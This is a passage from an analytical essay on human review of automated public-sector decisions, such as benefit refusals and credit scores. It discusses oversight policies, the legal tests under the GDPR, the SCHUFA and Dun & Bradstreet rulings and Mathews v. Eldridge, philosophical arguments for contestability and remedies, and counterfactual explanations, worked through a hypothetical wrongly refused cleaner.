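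Reviewers who often override an AI system can still be reviewing badly. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk tools. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that in several places they did so mainly to detain people the tool had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

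Human review is more than a formality when reviewers override wrong outputs more often than right ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This field evidence from experienced staff weighs against any general claim that people cannot catch a machine's mistakes.

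An organisation can run a similar test deliberately by planting misleading data or outputs and seeing whether reviewers notice, as AP suggests. The benefits agency could mix 50 wrong and 50 right refusals of invented applicants into the officers' work. If officers overrode 20 of the wrong refusals and 2 of the right ones, they would clearly be telling them apart. With only 50 wrong refusals, though, the 40 per cent catch rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, so the agency should use the results to improve the process before using them to grade individuals.

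### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green argues that governments have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. He examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings on American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

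Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. An organisation can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing, and in fields such as criminal justice a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Reviewers who have discretion to override an algorithm can do so wrongly as well as rightly. None of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement, though together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which risk scores led people to give risk more weight than other considerations, such as fairness to the defendant.

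The second finding is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

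Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, starting with a written explanation of why it suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, and would leave decisions that need a great deal of individual judgement mainly to people. If an agency plans to have staff oversee the algorithm, it would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and show that the combination improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could reject the system. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

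The benefits agency officers described earlier who overrode 5 per cent of correct outputs would fail such a test because they made more errors than they corrected, while those who overrode only 3 per cent would pass.

Green acknowledges the hotline study but gives it little weight against the rest of the evidence. The research reviewed earlier is more mixed than his first finding suggests, since people working with AI did better than either alone in tasks where people outperformed the AI. But this doesn't weaken his proposal much, because he asks only that an agency show its own staff can do the job. Public approval is a weaker safeguard, because councillors may approve a system to save money, and the people it wrongly refuses are unlikely to be a large share of their voters.

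### Roles for the person, and who takes the blame

Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers for responding to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, on the theory that people and machines will each do what they are better at. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combined system has problems of its own, and a person who is slow and biased may add those faults to the machine's rigidity. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision.

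Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its design and the organisation around it, and to begin by deciding what the person is for. They describe nine roles. A person may correct errors, keep the system working in an emergency, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, connect the system with its users, serve as a sign that somebody is involved, or be there because lawmakers want to preserve human jobs. Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulation covers people and machines together.

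The two proposals are compatible, since Green's concerns whether an agency may use a system and Crootof and colleagues' concerns how to arrange the people in it. They could still lead to different decisions. If tests showed that benefits officers did not make decisions more accurate, the agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard under Green's approach. Under Crootof and colleagues' list, it could still keep them for another purpose, such as explaining refusals to applicants in person, as long as it did not also claim that they catch errors.

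Taking responsibility is the role that organisations can most easily misuse. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

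Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. All three companies that helped produce the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

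Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, American investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's system, which did too little to detect such distraction. A benefits agency could distinguish an officer's fault from the system's by giving the same file to several other officers under the same conditions. If most of them also approve the cleaner's refusal, disciplining the officer who signed it will not prevent similar mistakes.

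### Legal tests of human involvement

Whether human review is real also has legal consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do.

European data protection authorities have issued joint guidance to prevent this. According to AP, the guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. AP's consultation document adds practical questions, such as whether staff have daily targets and how easily they can correct the data. AP does not treat the document as a checklist, and it sets no minimum review time because the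 time needed depends on the decision. AP also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave a gap in applicants' protection, because the credit agency would deny having decided anything and the bank often could not explain the score.

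The ruling depends on how much the score influences the outcome, and a bank employee's signature does not settle that. It leaves some uncertainty about careful reviewers who usually agree with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but as with RisCanvi, reviewers may agree with a score often for several reasons. The ruling also concerned two separate companies, one that produced the score and one that made the decision. When one agency does both, an applicant at least knows whom to ask.

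California's privacy regulations for businesses set three conditions for human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An organisation can check these conditions more easily than it can decide what "meaningful" means. But they don't set a minimum review time or protect reviewers from punishment, so a reviewer like the Polish advisers could have the authority to change a decision but be afraid to use it.

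### Three minutes per file

Suppose the benefits agency gives a caseworker three minutes for each refusal. Her screen shows the score, a short reason and a button to approve the refusal. She has the authority to override it, but she would have to write a justification, and the time would count against her daily target. In the cleaner's case she sees a score of 0.44 and "income above limit", and approves the refusal. She has considered almost none of the relevant data, so under the European guidance the decision is still solely automated.

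Now suppose she also sees the application and the tax record, has been trained, and may put any file on hold without affecting her target. In three minutes she can notice that the cleaner declared no income while the tax record shows wages. She can't find out which is right in that time, but she can hold the file and call the employer later. The table compares the two arrangements as if California's rules for businesses applied to the agency.

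| Legal test | Score only, three-minute limit | Full file, with power to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| European guidance | Fails, because she does not consider all relevant data | Probably passes, if she uses the power |
| AP's consultation document | Fails on information and almost certainly on time | Depends on whether she feels free to hold and override |
| SCHUFA ruling | The score probably counts as the decision | Unclear, if low scores still nearly always lead to refusal |
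| California's three conditions | Fails, because she analyses no other information | Probably passes |

The better arrangement need not take much more staff time. Spending three minutes on each of the 3,000 refusals takes 150 hours. If caseworkers hold one refusal in ten for closer review and spend another 20 minutes on each of those, they add 100 hours. The total of 250 hours is half the time the agency would need to spend ten minutes on every refusal, and the cleaner's file would get 23 minutes.

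## Why affected people are owed review and remedy

The caseworker with the full file can hold the cleaner's case and call the employer, but the cleaner cannot make her do either. Even an agency with real internal checks may still owe applicants a review when they ask for one, and payment if the refusal was wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have offered six main arguments for this. Some support only a second decision based on better facts, while others support a human listener, someone who must answer for the outcome, or payment.

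### Facts that only the applicant has

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story but argues that it does not justify a general right to have a person decide.

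Taylor's case and the cleaner's support the same argument. Some decisions are wrong because the system lacks a fact or has an incorrect one. The affected person often knows the correct fact and wants to supply it. An organisation should adopt a safeguard when the errors it prevents matter more than the burden it adds. So the organisation should let affected people submit these facts, and should then reconsider its decision.

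American constitutional law has a well-known method for weighing such a safeguard against its cost. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and his payments stopped. He sued, arguing that the constitutional guarantee of due process gave him a hearing first. The Supreme Court decided the case in 1976. According to the summary in vLex's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it considered three factors:

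- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, which includes the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge lost. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, contrasts his case with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments to people who had barely enough to live on. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the important evidence came from doctors, who could give it in writing. Eldridge had also been able to respond to the agency's tentative findings, and he would receive full back payment if he won later.

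The three factors, used as a method, favour the cleaner. She needs the money for rent, so her interest resembles that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. One refusal in five is wrong, and reading her letter of dismissal would settle the matter in a few minutes. In *Mathews*, the Court held only that the full hearing could wait until after the payments stopped. Eldridge could still ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative judge, and finally a court's judgment, so it does not follow from the case that an agency may do without review.

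The risk of error is the hardest of the three factors to measure. The parties in *Mathews* cited reversal rates from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions. An overall rate counts every decision that was not appealed as correct, while a rate among appeals covers only people who persisted. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add evidence at any stage. In 1973, 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination. A reversal should therefore not always be treated as the first official's mistake, but the role of new evidence also supports the argument for review, since review is supposed to bring such evidence in.

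Citron objects in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that this balancing suits automated systems badly. Working out a system's logic takes a large one-time effort, while the benefit grows with each decision corrected. Suppose it would take 300 hours to find out how old tax records enter the benefits agency's scores. No single refusal would justify that effort. But if the same fault caused 300 of the 600 wrongful refusals, the investigation would take one hour for each person it helped. A tribunal that looks at one case at a time would probably never order it.

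### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq accepts that people like Taylor may have information that the system lacks, but he doubts that a right to human review would reduce errors overall. Reviewers make mistakes too, and he cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk tools. He also expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals. Some people whom the system rightly refused will offer false information, and reviewers have no easy way to detect it. Huq limits his argument to decisions by the state.

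Whether appeals add more errors than they correct depends on how many come from people with a good case. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers grant 80 per cent of appeals from eligible people and 30 per cent of appeals from ineligible people. If refused applicants appealed at random, 20 of every 100 appeals would come from eligible people, and reviewers would correct 16 errors and make 24 new ones. If half the appeals came from eligible people, reviewers would correct 40 errors and make 15. Corrections equal new errors when about 27 per cent of appeals come from eligible people, which happens if eligible people are one and a half times as likely to appeal as ineligible people. That seems a modest requirement, since eligible people are the ones with a letter to send. If the agency regards a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful grant, appeals reduce harm even when people appeal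 at random.

This calculation does not resolve the worry about class, because the eligible people who appeal may be the better-off ones. Appeals also still cost others money, and the *Mathews* opinion warns that the cost of protecting people who are probably undeserving may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". If each appeal takes one hour and eligible people file half of them, the agency spends two and a half hours for each eligible person it pays, and it also loses the money it grants wrongly. Yet the people it wrongly refused are deserving too. Without review they bear the whole loss from the agency's mistakes, and they are the applicants least able to afford it.

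Huq adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so a new fact from the applicant cannot matter. This is a good reply to someone who wants an exception the rules do not allow, but it does not answer the cleaner, because the rules already count income and she disputes only the figure on record. Huq would deal with bad records by improving the data, and he fears that case-by-case review will delay that.

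He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than engineers do, to mean that the system does not rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's usual performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of the argument in Psyche, proposes enforcing this right through mandatory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits.

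The Psyche article's main example is MiDAS, a system for handling unemployment claims that Michigan introduced in 2013 and withdrew in 2015. Of 40,195 claims marked as fraudulent by its algorithm alone, about 85 per cent were not fraudulent. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were false, which the article calls not much better than flipping a coin. The most important repair was clearly a better system. But if the two groups of claims were similar, which the figures don't establish, human involvement roughly halved the share of false accusations. And until the state withdrew MiDAS, people accused of fraud needed some way to clear themselves.

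The two rights are compatible. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right in addition to rules for whole systems. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many, which may save money in the long run. Huq himself acknowledges that individual reviews might help diagnose a faulty system. The remaining disagreement is largely about budgets, and he has a point there, because an agency that spends its whole budget on appeals and none on fixing its data feed will keep refusing people for the same reason.

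### Being heard as a person

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for treating accuracy as the only purpose of procedure, and later looked for a theory of procedure based on dignity. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying the law to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because the person has her own view of what she did and why.

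On this view, an official who decides about someone without listening to her treats her as an object to manage. Public bodies must not treat people that way, so they must hear a person before deciding, even when nothing she could say would change the result. Unlike the argument from missing facts, this one applies to the 2,400 applicants whom the benefits agency rightly refused.

Huq rejects the argument that respect for people requires a human decision. Legislatures and agencies often change people's rights through general rules without hearing each person, and few object. But a general rule doesn't single anyone out, and he accepts that at least some welfare decisions are of the individual kind for which due process may require a hearing. He also questions whether a human listener shows more respect. A hurried official may dislike an applicant or make her describe her failings to a powerful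 stranger. People who claim benefits, who often face stigma, might find a machine less humiliating.

That is a serious objection to bad hearings. An agency could meet much of it by letting applicants choose a meeting, a telephone call or a written form. Huq also suggests that the wish for a human listener may fade, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. Experiments on how fair people find different procedures cannot settle this, because they measure only what people feel now. Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part as morally responsible equals. Huq does not find this convincing, but he concedes that examples from existing law cannot refute it.

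Whether a human has to hear the affected person depends on what respect consists of. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which concerns courts, distinguishes respect for people as rational, autonomous agents from respect for them as social beings who have relationships with others. A machine that changed its decision in response to good reasons might show the first kind of respect, but it is much harder to see how it could show the second.

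The need for a human decision-maker also depends on what is being decided. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and perhaps never will be, though they concede that people often review algorithmic output badly. Huq agrees that machines are unsuited to ethical questions. So if an applicant gave up her job to nurse a dying parent, and the rules require a good reason for leaving, both sides would want a person to decide whether she had one. Neither argument justifies a human decision-maker for the cleaner when the only question is whether she still earns wages.

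### A decision on her own case

A model's decision about an applicant is based on what happened in earlier cases with similar records. The Oxford researcher Reuben Binns contrasts this with individual justice, the ideal that each case should be assessed on its own merits. Two people with identical records may differ in some way that matters, and nobody can list all such differences beforehand. Somebody who can recognise an unforeseen difference must therefore be able to influence the decision, and Binns thinks this is a role for human judgement.

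Huq replies that people generalise too. An officer who suspects that cleaners often take cash payments is also judging the applicant by her group. Designers can also give an algorithm any relevant information reasonably available, including facts specific to one person.

Huq does see some merit in the argument, which he explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. A penalty based on evidence like the owner's does not deter anyone, because people can receive it whatever they do. Huq concludes that statistical evidence may be inadequate for assigning blame for past conduct,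 but he sees no general objection to using it for predictions.

He then says that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no grounds for complaint. This seems wrong for the people MiDAS accused. They faced heavy financial penalties for fraud, and each had an obvious interest in not being penalized for what people with similar records had done. Eligibility for a benefit also depends mostly on existing facts, not predictions. The cleaner's letter is the friend's kind of evidence, because her employer would not have written it if she still had the job.

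Not everyone can expect a full investigation. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that three considerations determine whether a rule respects a person's right to be an exception: how well the rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it may do. The cleaner has a strong claim on all three. The system left out the one fact that distinguishes her from people with steady wages, her score is close to the threshold, and she may lose her home because of the refusal. Someone whose free trial of a streaming service ended early would have a weak claim.

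Relying on individual judgement can also let prejudice affect decisions. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to fit sentences to offenders. Huq cites studies that found differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some found that racial disparities also grew. The rule that reviewers must name a missing fact would limit this danger, and so would comparing their decisions across groups. An agency could also bar reviewers from making anyone's outcome worse, which would protect people who appeal, but reviewers might still be more generous to some groups than to others.

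### Power that people can challenge

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that people are unfree when somebody can interfere in their lives without having to take their interests into account. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. A benefits agency has great power over people without an income. If they cannot effectively challenge its decisions, they cannot make it take their interests into account, and its power over them is arbitrary, however accurate its system is. They must therefore have an effective way to challenge its decisions.

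Citron shows how automation can make this worse. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. At the benefits agency, for example, no statute mentions a threshold of 0.5. Hearings may not help much, since hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is infallible. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, warn that scoring systems could launder biased and arbitrary data into stigmatising scores. They want regulators to test the systems, and they want individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge the results.

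Affected people may not need to hold the power to challenge decisions themselves, since elections, courts and auditors also constrain agencies. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can constrain them. He points out that American criminal defendants have had procedural rights for half a century, and the state found other ways to get what it wanted. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

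An appeal would oblige the agency to answer the cleaner, though it would not make her the agency's equal. An audit does not oblige the agency to answer her, and if the agency commissions the audit and may ignore it, she still depends on the agency's goodwill. Agencies sometimes gain from their errors. After Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because state law imposed large penalties for fraud. An independent ombudsman who had to take up each complaint and could order a new decision would satisfy Pettit's argument much better than such an audit, but that ombudsman would be hearing appeals.

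The power to complain also does little good if the agency may give any answer it likes. Kaminski and Urban classify systems for contesting decisions by whether the law sets detailed rules or broad standards, and whether it emphasises procedure or gives people substantive rights. A purely procedural right would let the cleaner send her letter and receive a reply. She also needs a substantive standard that determines when she wins, such as a duty to pay anyone who meets the income limit.

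### Someone to answer for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and that machines that learn may behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators could predict or control. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm these machines do. Matthias's diagnosis becomes an argument for review if we add the premise that people harmed by a decision are owed somebody who answers for it. Organisations must then arrange their systems so that somebody can answer for such decisions.

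In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" of a system, drawing on the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

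Both conditions can be met without a person approving each decision, and an officer's approval does not guarantee that either is met. The benefits system fails the tracking condition in the cleaner's case because it responds to wages she no longer earns. It fails the tracing condition if the managers who chose the tax data never learned how old the records could be and nobody else who understood the problem was responsible for it.

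The responsibility gap is narrower here than in Matthias's account, because anyone who buys tax data can foresee that some of it will be out of date. Huq notes that people choose a system's training data, inputs and goals, and argues from this that machine decisions rest on human reasons. Those choices also help identify who should answer for the decisions. A legislature could also make the agency liable whether or not anyone was at fault. That would get the cleaner her money, but not an explanation from someone who understood what went wrong.

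A junior officer whose name appears on every letter is usually the wrong person to hold accountable, because she cannot change the system's threshold or data feed. Blaming her would make her another example of what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The accountable person needs authority over the system but need not be the one who reviews the case.

### Repairing the wrong

The arguments so far entitle the cleaner to a fair hearing and a good explanation, but not necessarily to any money. The legal philosopher John Gardner explained why a wrongdoer also has to repair what it did. When somebody fails to perform a duty, the reasons behind it remain as reasons to do the next best thing. The agency had a duty to pay the cleaner in the month when she lost her income, and it did not. It should therefore pay her now and make up for the harm the delay caused, as far as it can.

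Huq would object to calling the refusal of her claim a wrong. He argues that an error alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that some convictions will be mistaken. For him, the question is whether a flawed system made the decision. But accepting in advance that some decisions will be wrong does not justify leaving one in place once someone has shown it is wrong. The agency's duty to pay eligible people also does not depend on whether it was careless.

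His objection is stronger where the applicant had no entitlement. If a lender assesses a borrower carefully and refuses her, but she would have repaid, it has made a mistake but probably has not wronged her. She may deserve a fresh look if she has new information, and compensation only if the lender broke a duty, for instance by discriminating or using a record it knew to be false.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on states to ensure access to an effective remedy for business-related abuses, and on companies to help repair harm they caused or contributed to. The principles are not binding in themselves. They concern harm to human rights, and not every mistaken decision causes such harm.

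A remedy also differs from advice on how to get a better result next time. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes technical work on "recourse", in which software lists the changes that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Other researchers have pointed out that this approach assumes the decision was correct. For the cleaner, such a list might include reducing her income, even though she has none. Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals.

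If the agency has to repair its wrongs, it seems odd to make the wronged person do the work. An appeal takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the rules, and a woman about to lose her home may have little of these. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the reasons people do not go to court. This objection counts against relying on appeals alone, and Gardner's argument partly answers it. The agency has a duty to pay whether or not anyone complains, so once one appeal has exposed the old tax records, it should look for the other people they affected. It should also help people to appeal and, where it can, check income with employers itself.

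### What a second machine could do

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from contesting whether the organisation followed the relevant rules. The paper proposes that every contestable system come with a formal specification of those rules, so that a person or another machine can check a disputed decision against it. Its example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. A checkable rule might be that the airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper tier before it offers a more expensive one.

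They expect this to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. In the cleaner's case, the result depends largely on the specification. If it only requires the system to refuse scores below 0.5, a second machine would confirm the refusal. If it also requires somebody to resolve any conflict between declared and recorded income, the machine would find the breach. The machine still could not find out on its own that her job had ended. She would have to send the letter, and the machine would have to be able to read it and judge whether it was genuine.

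In the table, a hearing means any real chance to put one's case, including in writing.

| Argument | Hearing | Reasons | Human reviewer | Remedy | Could a second machine satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She holds facts that the system lacks | Yes | Enough to know which facts to send | Only where people check such facts better | A corrected decision | Yes, if it can take in and test new evidence |
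| Being heard is part of being treated as a person | Yes, even if the result cannot change | Yes, to show that somebody considered what she said | Yes, if respect is a relationship between people | Not by itself | Doubtful |
| She should be judged on her own case | Yes | Yes, to show which features decided it | For moral questions and unforeseen facts | A corrected decision | Partly, where the rules and data have a place for the facts |
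| Power must be open to challenge | Yes | Yes | Not always, but the reviewer must be independent | Yes, or the challenge has no force | Only to check compliance, and under independent control |
| Someone must answer for the outcome | Not by itself | Yes, from a person who understands the system | No, but a person must answer for the system | Not by itself | No, though its records can help to trace who is responsible |
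| Whoever wrongs another must repair it | Only to establish the wrong and the loss | An acknowledgement of what went wrong | No | Yes | It could calculate and send the payment, but the agency owes it |

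## What people must be told before they can challenge a decision

Suppose an agency refuses a cleaner benefits because it thinks she still earns wages. Her letter of dismissal would settle the case, but she will send it only if she knows the reason for the refusal. If the agency tells her only that she does not qualify, she may suspect her savings, her address or a missing form, and anything she writes in an appeal will be a guess.

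To challenge a decision, a person has to know that it has been made, that an automated system had a part in it, which data and reasons it was based on, and how and by when to object. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that some American states using algorithms to make decisions had failed to tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately or given too little information about how to appeal.

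### Notice of the decision

People who apply for a benefit expect an answer, so they notice if none arrives. Other automated decisions are easier to miss. A job applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether software rejected her, a recruiter did, or the employer never filled the post.

Knowing that an automated system took part in a decision suggests where to look for the mistake, since an outdated or mismatched record is a more likely cause than an officer's dislike of the person. Some legal rights also depend on whether a system was involved, but many people do not know they have them. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports a survey for AP, the Dutch data protection authority, in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. A notice that mentions "automated processing" without naming that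 right would not help them much.

Instructions for objecting are often missing too. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content removal. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never received a response.

### Explanations, reasons and advice

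Organisations use the word "explanation" for several different things. A simplified version of the benefits agency's model helps to separate them:

Score = 0.80 − 0.03 × recorded monthly income in hundreds of euros + 0.04 × number of dependent children

The cleaner has no children, and the tax record shows wages of €1,200 a month. Her score is therefore 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

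An explanation of the model describes how the model treats every applicant. The agency could say that a higher income lowers the score, that having children raises it, and that income usually has the larger effect. The cleaner could have read this before she applied. She would learn from it that income matters, but not what the agency believes her income is.

A reason for a decision connects a fact about the affected person to a rule, as in "Your tax record shows wages of €1,200 a month, which is too high for a person without children." The person can see at once if the fact is out of date, and somebody else can check whether the rule exists and is lawful. Neither check is possible if the person is told only "Your score was 0.44."

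Advice tells an applicant what to change to get a different result next time. This helps someone the agency was right to refuse, but it can cost a wrongly refused person money. If the agency wrongly refuses a cleaner and tells her to apply again when her income falls, she may succeed three months later but lose three months of benefit that a successful appeal could have restored.

### Counterfactual explanations

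In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the result. The organisation doesn't have to describe the inside of the model, because software can vary the inputs and record how the output changes. The researchers wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a different result.

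The software looks for an invented record *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (score of *x*′ − target score)² + distance between *x* and *x*′

Here *x* is the applicant's actual record. The first term penalises invented records whose score misses the target, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from the real one. The software raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target.

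In the cleaner's case, the target is 0.5. Lowering her recorded income by €200 reaches it exactly. Adding one child gives only 0.48, and adding two gives 0.52. To compare euros with children, the software can divide each change by the amount that feature typically varies among applicants. If income typically varies by €400 and the number of children by one, the income change has a distance of 0.5 and the two children a distance of 2. The income change is smaller, so the explanation is "If your recorded income had been €1,000 a month instead of €1,200, you would have received the benefit."

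This is useless as advice to a woman who earns nothing, but the words "instead of €1,200" show her that the agency recorded wages she did not earn. If the agency wrote only that an income €200 lower would have been enough, she would have to work that out herself. For an appeal, a copy of the record is usually more useful than a counterfactual.

A counterfactual can also expose an unfair rule. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a man in Finland whose loan application was automatically refused. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could hardly change his sex or mother tongue, but the explanation gave him grounds to complain of discrimination.

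Software designed to give advice might not have shown the Finnish borrower that his sex and mother tongue affected the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that one such tool lists only "actionable" changes, those that an applicant could make. That tool would have left out both traits and perhaps suggested a smaller loan. An organisation that wants people to be able to contest its decisions should therefore include traits they cannot change when it searches for counterfactuals.

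| What the letter contains | Applicant whose record is wrong | Applicant who faces an unfair rule | Applicant whom the agency rightly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model works | Learns that income matters | Can see the rule if the letter lists every factor | Can judge whether to apply again |
| The data used and the reason | Can see the error | Can see which fact counted against them | Can confirm that the facts are right |
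| The smallest change that alters the result | Can infer the error if the letter gives the recorded value | Can see the rule only if the search covers fixed traits | Learns how close they came |

### The ruling in Dun and Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much an organisation must reveal about an automated decision. According to the court's press release on the case (C-203/22), *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, reports that her credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask how the company had reached its result.

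In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. An Austrian court dismissed the company's challenge to that order in October 2019, but Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling. When the customer contested their refusal, another court asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to tell her. The EU court answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

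The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", from which the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give the explanation even if its system is complex.

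The Court added that a national court may accept an explanation of how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say that such an explanation would always be enough. If the agency told the cleaner about a €200 difference but not what income it had recorded, its explanation would probably fail, because she still could not tell how it had used her data.

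Companies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

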